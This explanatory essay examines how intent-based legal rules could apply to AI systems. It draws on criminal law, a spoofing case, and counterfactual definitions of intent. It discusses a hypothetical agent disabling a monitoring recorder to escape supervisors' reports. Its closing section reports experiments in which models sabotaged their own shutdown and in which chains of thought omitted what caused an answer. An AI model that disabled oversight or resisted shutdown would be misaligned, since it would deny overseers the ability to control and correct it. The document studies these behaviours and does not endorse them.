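# Rules That Depend on What an AI System Intended, and How They Work When Intent Cannot Be Measured

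## How law uses states of mind, and what changes when software acts

Many legal rules apply only if a person had a particular state of mind. A guest who leaves with someone else's coat commits theft if she knew it wasn't hers and meant to keep it, but not if she thought it was hers. A mental-state category is a legal or policy category that applies only if someone or something intended, knew or believed something, or meant to deceive. Criminal lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind".

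Legislators and AI companies have begun to apply states of mind to artificial intelligence. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report certain cases in which a model deceives them, and the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of purposeful manipulation. Rules like these raise the questions of whether an AI system has intentions at all and whether a regulator or a court could establish what they were. These questions are separate because a system might have intentions that nobody can detect, and a regulator might find a workable test of "intent" for a system that has nothing like a mind.

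### The levels of fault

The standard American vocabulary comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, wrote for state legislatures to draw on. It has four levels. Suppose a landlord sets fire to his own building and a tenant dies. With respect to her death he acted:

- purposely, if her death was his "conscious object": he lit the fire to kill her;
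- knowingly, if he was aware that her death was practically certain: he wanted the insurance money, and knew that she was upstairs and could not walk;
- recklessly, if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk: he thought she might be at home and lit it anyway;
- negligently, if he should have been aware of such a risk and was not: he never thought about her, though her lights were on.

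Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Proof of a higher level satisfies a rule that requires only a lower one. Where a criminal statute names no level, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. Negligence differs from the other levels because it consists in the absence of a thought. The standard is objective, so the jury compares the landlord's conduct with a reasonable person's and does not have to decide what he was thinking.

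Under the code, "with intent" means only "purposely", so the landlord who wanted the insurance money did not intend his tenant's death, though he knew it would happen. An English court could call the same killing intentional. English lawyers distinguish direct intent, where the person is trying to bring about the result (he lights the fire to kill her), from oblique intent, where he has another aim but foresees the result as virtually certain (he lights it for the money, knowing she cannot get out). Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, written for students of a criminal law textbook, gives two cases. A man who acts in order to kill intends to kill even if he thinks he will probably fail. A man who burns down a house to frighten the occupant is not trying to kill, so the virtual-certainty test applies, and he probably did not intend the death.

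The authority for that test is the House of Lords' decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, and the child died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the boy seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords replaced the conviction with manslaughter, because "substantial risk" describes recklessness and murder needs foresight of a virtual certainty. In 1974, an earlier panel had upheld a murder conviction although the trial judge had referred only to high probability when directing the jury. Judges therefore set the boundary between intent and recklessness, and they have moved it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, added that "intent" need not mean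 the same thing throughout the criminal law. Hard cases did not worry him much, since a defendant who escapes a murder conviction can still go to prison for manslaughter. A reporting duty that depends on deception may have no such lesser category.

The distinction also applies to software. If an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, switches off a monitoring tool in order to work unobserved, it directly intends the loss of monitoring, supposing it has intentions at all. If it is freeing up memory and has information that this will stop the tool, the loss of monitoring is a side effect and at most obliquely intended. Computer scientists have tried to define the distinction precisely by asking what the system would have done if circumstances had been different.

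### How courts establish intent in people

Nobody measures human intent either. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, repeated the old observation that direct evidence of a defendant's mental state is usually "difficult or impossible" to provide. Juries may therefore infer it from circumstances. In practice, they look at what the defendant did, how he planned it, what he hid, and what he and others say about it in testimony.

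Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on crime and generative AI, compares two prosecutions that illustrate how conduct can be used to prove intent. Backpage was a website full of prostitution advertisements. To convict its officers under the federal Travel Act, prosecutors had to prove that they meant to promote the illegal trade. According to the indictment, staff edited the explicit wording out of advertisements and then published them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators, and capped the number of reports to a child-protection centre. Two officers pleaded guilty and testified, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx, the parcel carrier, was charged with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the government dropped the case four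 days into the trial. The government alleged that both companies knew a good deal about the illegal trade, but the Backpage prosecutors could also show planning and concealment that made sense only if the aim was to promote it.

### Spoofing, where intent is the whole difference

Congress outlawed spoofing in commodities trading in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Seventh Circuit gave an example using corn futures, which are contracts for later delivery. A trader wants to buy at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see a glut, so the price falls and somebody fills his small order. He cancels the large orders within milliseconds, then runs the scheme in reverse to sell at a profit.

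Cancelling an order is lawful, and traders do it constantly. Coscia's lawyers said that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. Some legal orders are designed to cancel automatically, such as a fill-or-kill order, which disappears unless someone fills it in full at once. So a cancelled order on an exchange's records may be a crime or a routine event, depending on what the trader meant to do with it when he placed it.

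Michael Coscia traded this way for about ten weeks in 2011. One round in copper futures took roughly two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received three years in prison. On appeal he argued, among other things, that the evidence did not prove he intended to cancel the large orders.

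Part of that evidence was statistical. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A compliance director from a second exchange testified that traders normally use orders of about one size with one cancellation rate, whereas Coscia used two sizes with very different rates.

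The rest came from the software and its designer, Jeremiah Park. Coscia had commissioned two programs from Park, who testified that Coscia wanted them to act "[l]ike a decoy" and to "pump [the] market". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, as soon as anyone filled part of one, or once the small orders had gone through. The time limit alone made cancellation almost certain, which is a good answer to the defence's point that every trader cancels under some conditions. When asked in an earlier deposition why only the large orders had this protection, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed. I don't give it much thought beyond that."

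The appeal judges were deciding only whether a rational jury could have found intent on all this evidence, and they thought one "easily could". They also said that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily establishes spoofing. It is hard to say how much the numbers would have proved alone. Coscia's lawyers had cited a civil case in which a judge refused to infer from cancelled orders that nobody ever meant to trade on them. The Seventh Circuit distinguished that case partly because Coscia's cancellation rate was extreme and partly because he had commissioned a program to create the illusion.

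In this case, the software was the best evidence of Coscia's mental state, because Park's program set out Coscia's plan in rules that a witness could explain line by line. A trading agent that has learned its strategy from data has no such list of rules, and perhaps nobody ever asked for decoy orders.

### Whose state of mind

An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a hypothetical agent of this kind. A small trading firm trains an AI system to maximise returns and instructs it not to break securities law. Unknown to the firm, the training material includes a copy of the US Code from before 2010. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. Whether anyone has violated the statute depends on which of three candidates must have intended to cancel the orders.

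Suppose the rule refers to the system's own intent. The agent then spoofed if it placed its large orders intending to move the price and then cancel them. A regulator would need evidence of what the orders were for, and even with that evidence would have nobody to charge. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. Rules about the system's state of mind make more sense outside criminal law, for example as triggers for an incident report.

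A rule could instead depend on the state of mind of the developer, who builds the system, or the deployer, who puts it to use. These may be different companies that know different things. Coscia was a deployer, and the rule applied to him because he had asked for a decoy. The firm in the example asked for lawful profit and its people were negligent at worst, so the same rule does not apply to it. The evidence would come from design documents, emails and test results, as it would for any company.

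The user is the remaining possibility. In the Mondaq example the firm is its own user, but a customer of a trading app could also tell its agent to make demand look heavier than it is until his order goes through. He would be in the same position as Coscia, even though he commissioned no code, and his typed instruction would be the evidence against him. The app's maker would be in a much better position. According to Just Security's reading of the cases, a company that merely knows some customers misuse a general service does not share their intent, and prosecutors must show that it took part on purpose.

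The orders on the exchange could look identical in every version. If a rule against "deceptive AI" doesn't specify whose deception counts, whoever applies the rule first decides, and that is often the company itself.

### Two senses of "external"

People who say that nobody can verify an AI system's intent "externally" may mean from outside the model, where an observer sees what the system does and writes but has to guess at the computation behind it. Or they may mean from outside the company that holds the logs (records of what the system did) and the weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour). An engineer at the developer who reads transcripts is outside the model but inside the company, while a regulator with only a published summary is outside both.

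The difference between lacking access to evidence and lacking a method for determining intent is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company's control over access matters much less there, but a researcher with a complete copy of the weights still has no accepted way to determine an intention from them. Legislators can improve access by requiring companies to keep logs and hand them over, but they cannot create the missing method by passing a law. Access was the easier part of Coscia's case because prosecutors had the exchanges' own trading records, the programs' designer and the defendant's deposition. Much of the comparable material about an AI system is on the developer's own servers.

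### What the inference rests on

Jurors who infer intent from conduct rely on background facts about people that they seldom have to spell out. The most basic is that people share a psychology. A juror knows from her own mind what could lead someone to place an order he hopes nobody will accept. She doesn't know a language model this way, though she may feel that she does. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, cites psychological research on how readily people attribute purpose to anything that converses coherently and adapts to them. She could therefore be as confident about the model's intent as about Coscia's, with much less reason to be.

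Testimony can also help establish intent. Park testified under oath and under penalty of perjury, and the jury could compare Park's account of the program with Coscia's shrug about it. A model will also explain its conduct if asked, but it takes no oath and faces no penalty for lying, and how accurately its explanation reflects the process that produced the act is an open research question. The Mondaq article, drawing on the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, doubts that an AI agent has an "ascertainable intent that can be examined or queried".

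Inferring intent from conduct also relies on stable character. The jury could infer something about Coscia from ten weeks of trading because he was the same man, with the same plan, from August to October. Just Security notes that generative models often respond differently to the same input, so a particular output may not be reproducible, and a developer can also replace the model from one week to the next. This makes stable character a doubtful support for AI systems, but not a missing one. Investigators who have the model can run it thousands of times in the same situation, which no court could do with Coscia, and count how often it behaves in a given way. The count shows the model's propensity to behave that way under those conditions, but does not by itself show why.

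### Do the systems need intentions?

Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that AI agents, or at least current ones, do not have intentions the way humans do. They worry that if liability depends on intention and the program has none, the people behind it may escape liability. One of their examples is libel in the United States, where a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A language model that invents a scandal has no malice to prove. The requirement exists so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people, and a program has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin would judge the humans who design, deploy and use the program by objective standards such as reasonable care.

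Gervais and Nay think this relies too much on psychology. They argue that courts use intent to decide who is bound, who is to blame and who carries a risk, and that it has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a man's sale of his farm, although he insisted he had signed as a joke, because his conduct had looked serious to the buyer. US statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" conclude with no human watching, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. So judges could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and attribute it to a human or a company, without deciding whether the system is conscious and without making it a legal person.

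In an experiment, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a small web server, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other routes, sometimes switching programming languages, and never changed the goal. Courts treat such persistence as a sign of purpose in people, and Gervais and Nay argue that it can count as one in software too.

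The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both hold humans and companies responsible for what the software does. Ayres and Balkin even allow the law to ascribe intentions, by presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The functional account is convincing for contracts, where the law needs to protect the other side's reasonable reliance, but it is weaker for crime. A jury that infers intent is usually trying to determine what the defendant actually intended. In 1960 the House of Lords did without that fact, deeming a man who had killed a policeman to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. The rule drew severe criticism, and Parliament reversed it in 1967.

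The experiment also leaves a gap, because persistence towards a goal such as "maximise returns" would look much the same in a spoofer and in an aggressive but honest trader. The spoofing statute depends more narrowly on what the trader planned to do with a particular order when placing it. In the fifty trials, the researchers knew the system's purpose because they had specified it. When the purpose is not known beforehand, somebody still has to decide which facts make an outcome the purpose of a system's conduct and which make it a by-product.

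## Defining intent by what a system would have done otherwise

A prosecutor who wants to know why a landlord burned down his building could ask what he would have done if the insurer had already paid him. Presumably he would not have lit the fire, so he lit it for the money. If his tenant had already died of a heart attack, he would still have lit it, so he did not light it to kill her.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent for AI systems using questions of this kind. It compares the action the agent chose with another it could have chosen, supposing that the outcome was certain to follow from the other action too. If the other action would then have been just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. If it would still have been worse, the outcome alone does not explain the choice. The definition covers only direct intent, so a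 side effect does not count even if the agent clearly foresaw it.

### The stopped recorder

In an invented example of an agent switching off a monitoring tool, a company sets an AI agent to work on a server, where a small program called the recorder logs what the agent does. The agent issues one command that stops all background processes, including the recorder. By the agent's own standards, stopping the processes is worth 10 points, and leaving them running would have been worth 4. The example has two versions, which differ only in where the 6-point difference comes from.

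In the memory version, the background processes take up memory that the agent needs for its task. The recorder uses almost none of it, and the agent's score doesn't depend on whether the recorder is running. If the recorder were going to be off anyway, leaving the other processes alone would still be worth only 4, because the memory would still be full. Stopping the recorder was therefore a side effect. If the memory were going to be free anyway, leaving the processes alone would be worth 10, so the agent intended to free the memory.

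In the reports version, memory is plentiful. The recorder sends reports to the agent's supervisors, which make the agent lose 6 points. If the recorder were going to be off anyway, the agent would score 10 points by leaving everything else running, the same as by stopping everything. The agent therefore intended to stop the recorder.

| What is certain in advance | Leaving the processes on, memory version | Leaving the processes on, reports version |
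|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| The recorder is off | 4 | 10 |
| The memory is free | 10 | 4 |

The server's system log looks identical in both versions, with the same command and the same list of stopped processes. An investigator who has only the log can't apply the definition, because she doesn't know where the 6 points came from.

It matters that the recorder uses almost no memory. If the recorder had been filling the memory, the agent would have stopped it to free space, and so would have intended to stop it in the memory version too. The agent would still not have intended to escape supervision, because a guarantee that nobody would read the reports would not have freed any memory. A rule against "intentionally disabling oversight" could refer to stopping the recorder or to escaping supervision, and its drafters would have to say which.

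### The formula

Ward and colleagues work with a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Some of its variables stand for chance events, one for the agent's decision, and others for its utility, the quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible. The diagram represents the world as the agent takes it to be. The central condition of the definition is

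$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}} U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\Big]$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the policy that the agent followed, meaning a rule that fixes what it does in each situation it might observe;
- $\hat{\pi}$ is an alternative policy from a reference set, written $REF(\pi)$, of policies that the agent could have followed instead;
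- $U$ is a utility variable, $\mathbf{U}$ is the set of all of them, and $\sum$ adds them into a total score;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average total over everything that chance might do, weighted by probability, if the agent follows the policy in the subscript;
- $\mathbf{Y}$ is the set of variables that the guarantee covers, such as whether the recorder is running;
- $\mathbf{W}$ lists, for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$, the settings in which the guarantee applies, a setting being one complete way for the chance events to turn out;
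- the subscript $\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}$ means that in those settings each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$, whatever the agent now does.

The left side is what the agent expected from the policy it followed, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative plus the guarantee. When $\mathbf{Y}$ is the recorder, the inequality holds in the reports version (10 ≤ 10) but fails in the memory version (10 ≤ 4).

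The definition's last two conditions concern what $\mathbf{Y}$ contains. First, the outcome must belong to $\mathbf{Y}$, and the setting that actually occurred must be among those listed for it. Second, $\mathbf{Y}$ and its settings must be minimal, meaning that no smaller selection also satisfies the inequality. Without minimality, the investigator could guarantee both the memory and the recorder in the memory version, find that the inequality holds, and conclude that the agent intended both. Guaranteeing the memory alone satisfies the inequality, so minimality excludes the recorder.

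The definition uses sets because agents often act for several reasons at once. In one of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would have kept her money if giving it had achieved only one of these. She intended all three outcomes, but she did not intend to get the newsletter that the charity now sends her.

The settings keep lucky outcomes from counting as intended. Suppose a video app earns points for every minute a user watches, and he sometimes falls asleep with it on. The app does not intentionally keep him watching on those nights, because he would have "watched" whatever it showed. Under an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, the app does intend this, because a sleeping user is the best outcome it could have.

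Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through that outcome to the agent's utility. Such a path shows that intent is possible, but not that it is present. In the memory version, no arrow leads from the recorder to the score, so an auditor who could establish this could rule out intent without any numbers.

### Small motives and missing options

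If free memory is instead worth 5.9 points and an end to the reports 0.1, leaving the processes on with the memory guaranteed scores 9.9, just below the 10 for stopping everything. Both outcomes are then needed to explain the command, so the agent counts as having intended to stop the recorder, even though it would have issued the same command with no reports to escape. If issuing the command also subtracts 1 point, stopping everything scores 9, the memory is a sufficient reason again, and the end of the recorder is again a side effect. The definition has no threshold for how much a reason must matter, and training could easily leave a system with a slight aversion to something like monitoring.

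The definition is also sensitive to the choice of reference set, the alternatives with which an action is compared. The spoofing statute, which requires an intent to cancel, shows why. If the alternative is placing no large orders, the spoofer intended to move the price, because placing none would have been just as good if the price was going to move anyway. The cancellation is no part of that explanation. If the alternative is placing the orders and leaving them open, he intended the cancellation, because leaving them open would have been just as good only if they were certain to disappear unfilled. Whether he had the intent the statute requires therefore depends on whether the set includes leaving the orders open. Ward and colleagues leave the choice of set to whoever applies the definition.

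With that option included, an honest trader who withdraws an order after bad news also intends the cancellation, but only in settings with bad news. Coscia's programs cancelled the large orders almost regardless of what happened. Unlike a count of cancelled orders, the definition can express this difference.

### Side effects that the agent foresaw

Criminal law often covers foreseen side effects, as oblique intent in England or as knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from these legal categories and restates four kinds of intent for software that learns its own behaviour.

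An agent has direct intent if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action could cause the result, and aims at it. As in English law, the result need not be likely. Ashton allows the aim to be explicit or implicit. It is implicit if the agent had another action available which, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause the result. Jurors do reason like this about a man who points a loaded gun at somebody's head and fires, but the implicit test is far too broad. Under that test, the agent in the memory version directly intended to stop the recorder, and a driverless car directly intends any crash it knowingly risks by leaving the garage. Ashton noticed a version of the garage problem and later dropped the clause.

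Means-end intent extends direct intent to the steps needed to achieve an intended result. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even if his ultimate purpose was good.

Ashton's oblique intent still requires the side effect to be almost certain, but it can follow from either the action itself or the result the agent aims at. The second option matters when the plan will probably fail. Ashton imagines a man who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. If the bomb works one time in ten, the passengers' deaths are unlikely when he plants it, but they are almost certain if the plane blows up, which is what he wants, so he obliquely intends to kill them. Similarly, the agent in the memory version obliquely intends to stop the recorder even if its command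 usually fails for lack of permission, as long as it represents the recorder as one of the processes that a successful command would stop. Ashton also reports that one legal scholar proposed an exception for results the person is trying to avoid, such as the injuries of a child whose father throws her out of a burning house to save her life.

To have ulterior intent, an agent must foresee a future situation in which it would intend the result, and must already be committed to acting that way if the situation arises. A system with a fixed policy arguably has this commitment from the day its owner deploys it. If the policy is to stop any recorder whose reports lose it points, the system has ulterior intent before anyone has installed a recorder. Ashton thinks the UK's law on criminal attempts would then imply that the system commits an offence as soon as it is deployed, and worries about the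 consequences. Another worry is that a system might arrange to have only one option, so that it no longer meets the requirement that it have a choice.

A rule that covers oblique intent treats both versions of the recorder story alike, as long as the agent foresaw that the recorder would stop, so the investigator no longer has to find out where the 6 points came from. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), makes the general point that the definition requires the agent's own estimate of what would happen otherwise, but not knowledge of the agent's utility function. Ashton presumed that anyone with access to an algorithm could simply observe such estimates, while allowing that some algorithms make none. This was optimistic for systems with billions of weights, where any such estimates are hard to locate.

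### Deception also needs a belief

Suppose the agent stops everything and then writes to its supervisor that the recorder is running normally. It presumably intends her to believe this, since it would have no reason to write if she were certain to believe it anyway. But an agent that truthfully reports a working recorder also intends its supervisor to believe what it writes, and so does an agent that is wrong because it read an out-of-date status page. A test of intent therefore gives the same answer for the lie, the true report and the mistake.

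They differ in whether the agent represents the recorder as off. The law treats this as a separate element. In Ashton's account of the English civil wrong of deceit, the claimant must show that the defendant represented something as a fact, knew that it was false, and intended the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant did so and was harmed as a result. The everyday concept is similar. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) takes a three-element version from psychological research: a false representation, knowledge that it is false, and the intent that the other person believe it.

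Some systems may be able to satisfy a rule's intent element but not its knowledge element. "Model-free" agents learn by trial and error which action to take in each state, and have no model of the world with which to predict consequences. Ashton and Franklin argue that these agents can still have intentions, because people act on habit without deliberating and philosophers generally count habitual actions as intentional. This is plausible for intent, but knowing that a statement is false seems to require some representation of what is true, and a system that only looks up its next action may have none.

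An investigator can try to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, for instance by giving it a task that goes better if it acts on the recorder's real state. But this inference assumes that the agent wants to do well at the task, and the recorder example showed that she has to know what the agent believes before she can infer what it wants from its actions.

### Scoring systems instead of outcomes

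Some proposals from 2026 rate how intentional a system's behaviour is in general, rather than whether it intended a particular outcome. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would give a system planning problems, tasks with software tools and deliberate interruptions, and score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence. The average puts the system in one of five levels, with the top two starting at 3.0 and 3.6. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, and Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that the lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

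They call the test "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark", and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that different raters would agree or that systems could not game it. Averaging the scores is also a problem, because a system with scores of 4, 0, 4, 4 and 3 also averages 3.0 and would reach the second-highest level with no foresight, which is close to the centre of what lawyers mean by intent. The separate scores are more informative than the average, and a developer could act on them, for example by reducing a system's memory or its freedom to start tasks.

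Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming "intentional" from a legal perspective* reports expert ratings of Anthropic's models on autonomy, persistence, signals that invite reliance or agreement, and how far their conduct departed from the original prompt while still serving a recognisable goal. The average score rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Norm Ai shares Gervais and Nay's functional view of intent and says it worked with Gervais on the research. Norm Ai (2026) also runs a "legal AI business", so it has a commercial interest in the result, and it is reporting its own measurements. Its post doesn't describe the tasks, the number of raters or how far they agreed. Even without the scores, it is believable that newer models persist longer and need less direction, but it is harder to say what a rise of two points means.

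Neither measure would help with the stopped recorder. The scores describe what kind of system the agent is, and it has the same abilities in both versions, so it would score much the same in each. Such scores may be a good reason to supervise some systems more closely than others. Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, a page about Chiappetta and Mahari's project, also suggests that a high enough score could trigger liability. But a score for general purposefulness is the wrong kind of evidence when liability depends on whether someone meant a particular result.

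### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

So far the agent's preferences have been given as part of the story, but a real investigator has to find them. Developers know what they rewarded in training, but a system can learn to pursue something else. Ward and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that was trained to collect a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. The obvious alternative is to infer the preferences from what the system does.

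Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's preferences cannot be inferred from its behaviour without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation cannot tell which pair produced the policy, because for every reward function, some planner turns it into that same policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot distinguish the true pair from false ones that would badly mislead anyone who relied on them.

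An agent that always chooses the option it likes most behaves exactly like a perverse agent, which has the opposite preferences and always chooses the option it likes least. The agent that stopped the recorder might dislike the reports and be competent, or it might enjoy them and be perverse. It might also have no preferences and follow a fixed rule. No amount of logging can rule out any of these explanations.

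One reply is that an investigator can go beyond the logs by changing the agent's surroundings and watching what it does. Ward and colleagues give a second, behavioural definition for this purpose, which needs no scores. Under this definition, the agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is certain to happen anyway. To apply it, the investigator switches the recorder off in advance and gives the agent the same task. In the memory version, the agent still stops everything, because 10 is better than 4.

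In the reports version both options are now worth 10, so the scores don't predict which one the agent will choose. The proof that the behavioural definition agrees with the original one therefore assumes that the agent departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher score. The investigator could also break the tie by deducting 1 point when the agent uses the command. Stopping everything is then worth 9 in both versions, while leaving the processes alone is worth 4 in the memory version and 10 in the reports version. The agent in the memory version would therefore stop everything, and the agent in the reports version would leave the processes alone. As a check, she could free the memory in advance and leave the recorder on, and the answers should reverse.

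Interventions therefore narrow the set of possible preferences considerably, but only among competent agents. The proof also assumes that the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it makes the best choice under every intervention. This rules out the perverse agent, which would get the same result as its competent twin on each of the investigator's tests. Courts assume that human defendants generally do what serves their aims, and it seems reasonable to start with the same assumption about a capable AI system.

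Clumsy agents are a more realistic problem. An agent that intends to stop the reports might also have learned in training to clear all background processes before any job. It would still issue the command when the recorder was already off, so the test would wrongly find no intent. A failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence that intent was absent. Adaptation is better evidence that it was present, but the behavioural definition applies to almost anything that responds to its surroundings, including a thermostat that leaves the heating off because the room is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They leave open how closely language models resemble one. They also assume that the observer's causal diagram matches the agent's. That assumption fails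 if the agent takes an unexpectedly silent recorder as a sign that somebody is testing it, because the investigator has then changed more than the one fact she meant to change.

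## What experiments can show about why a model acted

Testing for intent by behaviour requires changing one fact about the agent's situation and running the agent again. Researchers have done this with language models, usually without calling the result intent. They have also read the text models write while working, trained classifiers on models' internal activity, and run the same model many times to see whether it acts the same way each time.

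### Changing the situation

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. This might have been because o3 had something like a drive to survive, or because it had been given conflicting instructions.

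*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2025) tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that made the request would never submit anything. The team ran 1,000 episodes in each condition and counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance. A model that looked at a file before making the request counted as non-compliant, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

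| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, no advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Unclarified instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

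The last condition is the closest to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. It guarantees that the task gets finished but keeps the shutdown in place. The resistance disappeared, so finishing the task was a reason for resisting. A drive to survive should have produced some resistance in this condition too.

The threat of wiping is weaker evidence because the clearer instructions had already brought compliance to 100%. The threat condition shows only that an explicit order outweighs any wish to survive. The team accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain, and considers the set-up too noisy to measure one. Also, a model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs.

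The step from 84% to 100% involved a second change. Gemini had sometimes stopped making requests, apparently because it took this as the way to accept a shutdown, so the team also told it to keep requesting problems. Gemini may therefore have been trying to comply in some of the cases counted as resistance in the 84% condition.

Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without ending it, even with the wording that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and also found it less effective. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 later trials by Palisade on thirteen models. Several models still sometimes subverted the shutdown, and their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, they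 obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds an application's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If such details matter this much, an investigator who reconstructs an incident from an approximate prompt could easily get the wrong answer.

In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that clearer instructions don't show that the worrying reasoning was absent. A model may work out that staying switched on helps with almost any task, but give an explicit order more weight. Another commenter replied that reasoning about one assigned task is much easier to control than a goal the model carries from one context to the next.

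For a legal rule, these two positions differ little. In the runs where Gemini tampered with the shutdown script, it would presumably have left the script alone if the machine had been certain to stay on. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore intended to prevent the shutdown as a means of finishing its work. A rule against intentionally resisting shutdown would cover those runs, but a rule against an AI system pursuing its own goals probably would not, since the user had assigned the maths. The ambiguous instructions matter more for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent a repeat.

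This kind of experiment requires only the ability to rewrite a model's instructions and see its outputs. The DeepMind team repeated the last three conditions on a competitor's models, o3 and o4-mini, and saw no resistance in 500 runs of each. To explain a particular incident, an investigator also needs logs that record the exact prompt, the available tools and the model version.

### Reading the chain of thought

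The DeepMind team knew which instruction to clarify because it had read Gemini's chain of thought. In the runs where Gemini received the warning but did not comply, the reason given there was that it needed to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. The team then tested that explanation by changing the instructions.

Without such a test, the text is a less reliable guide. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer somebody else had given. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers knew the hint was the cause, and they checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. Only 20–30% of the chains did.

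Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that a model's failure to mention a hint is evidence of concealment, because nobody has established how often an honest reasoner would mention it. A student, for example, can be swayed by a neighbour's answer without noticing. The result does show that the model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what caused its answer.

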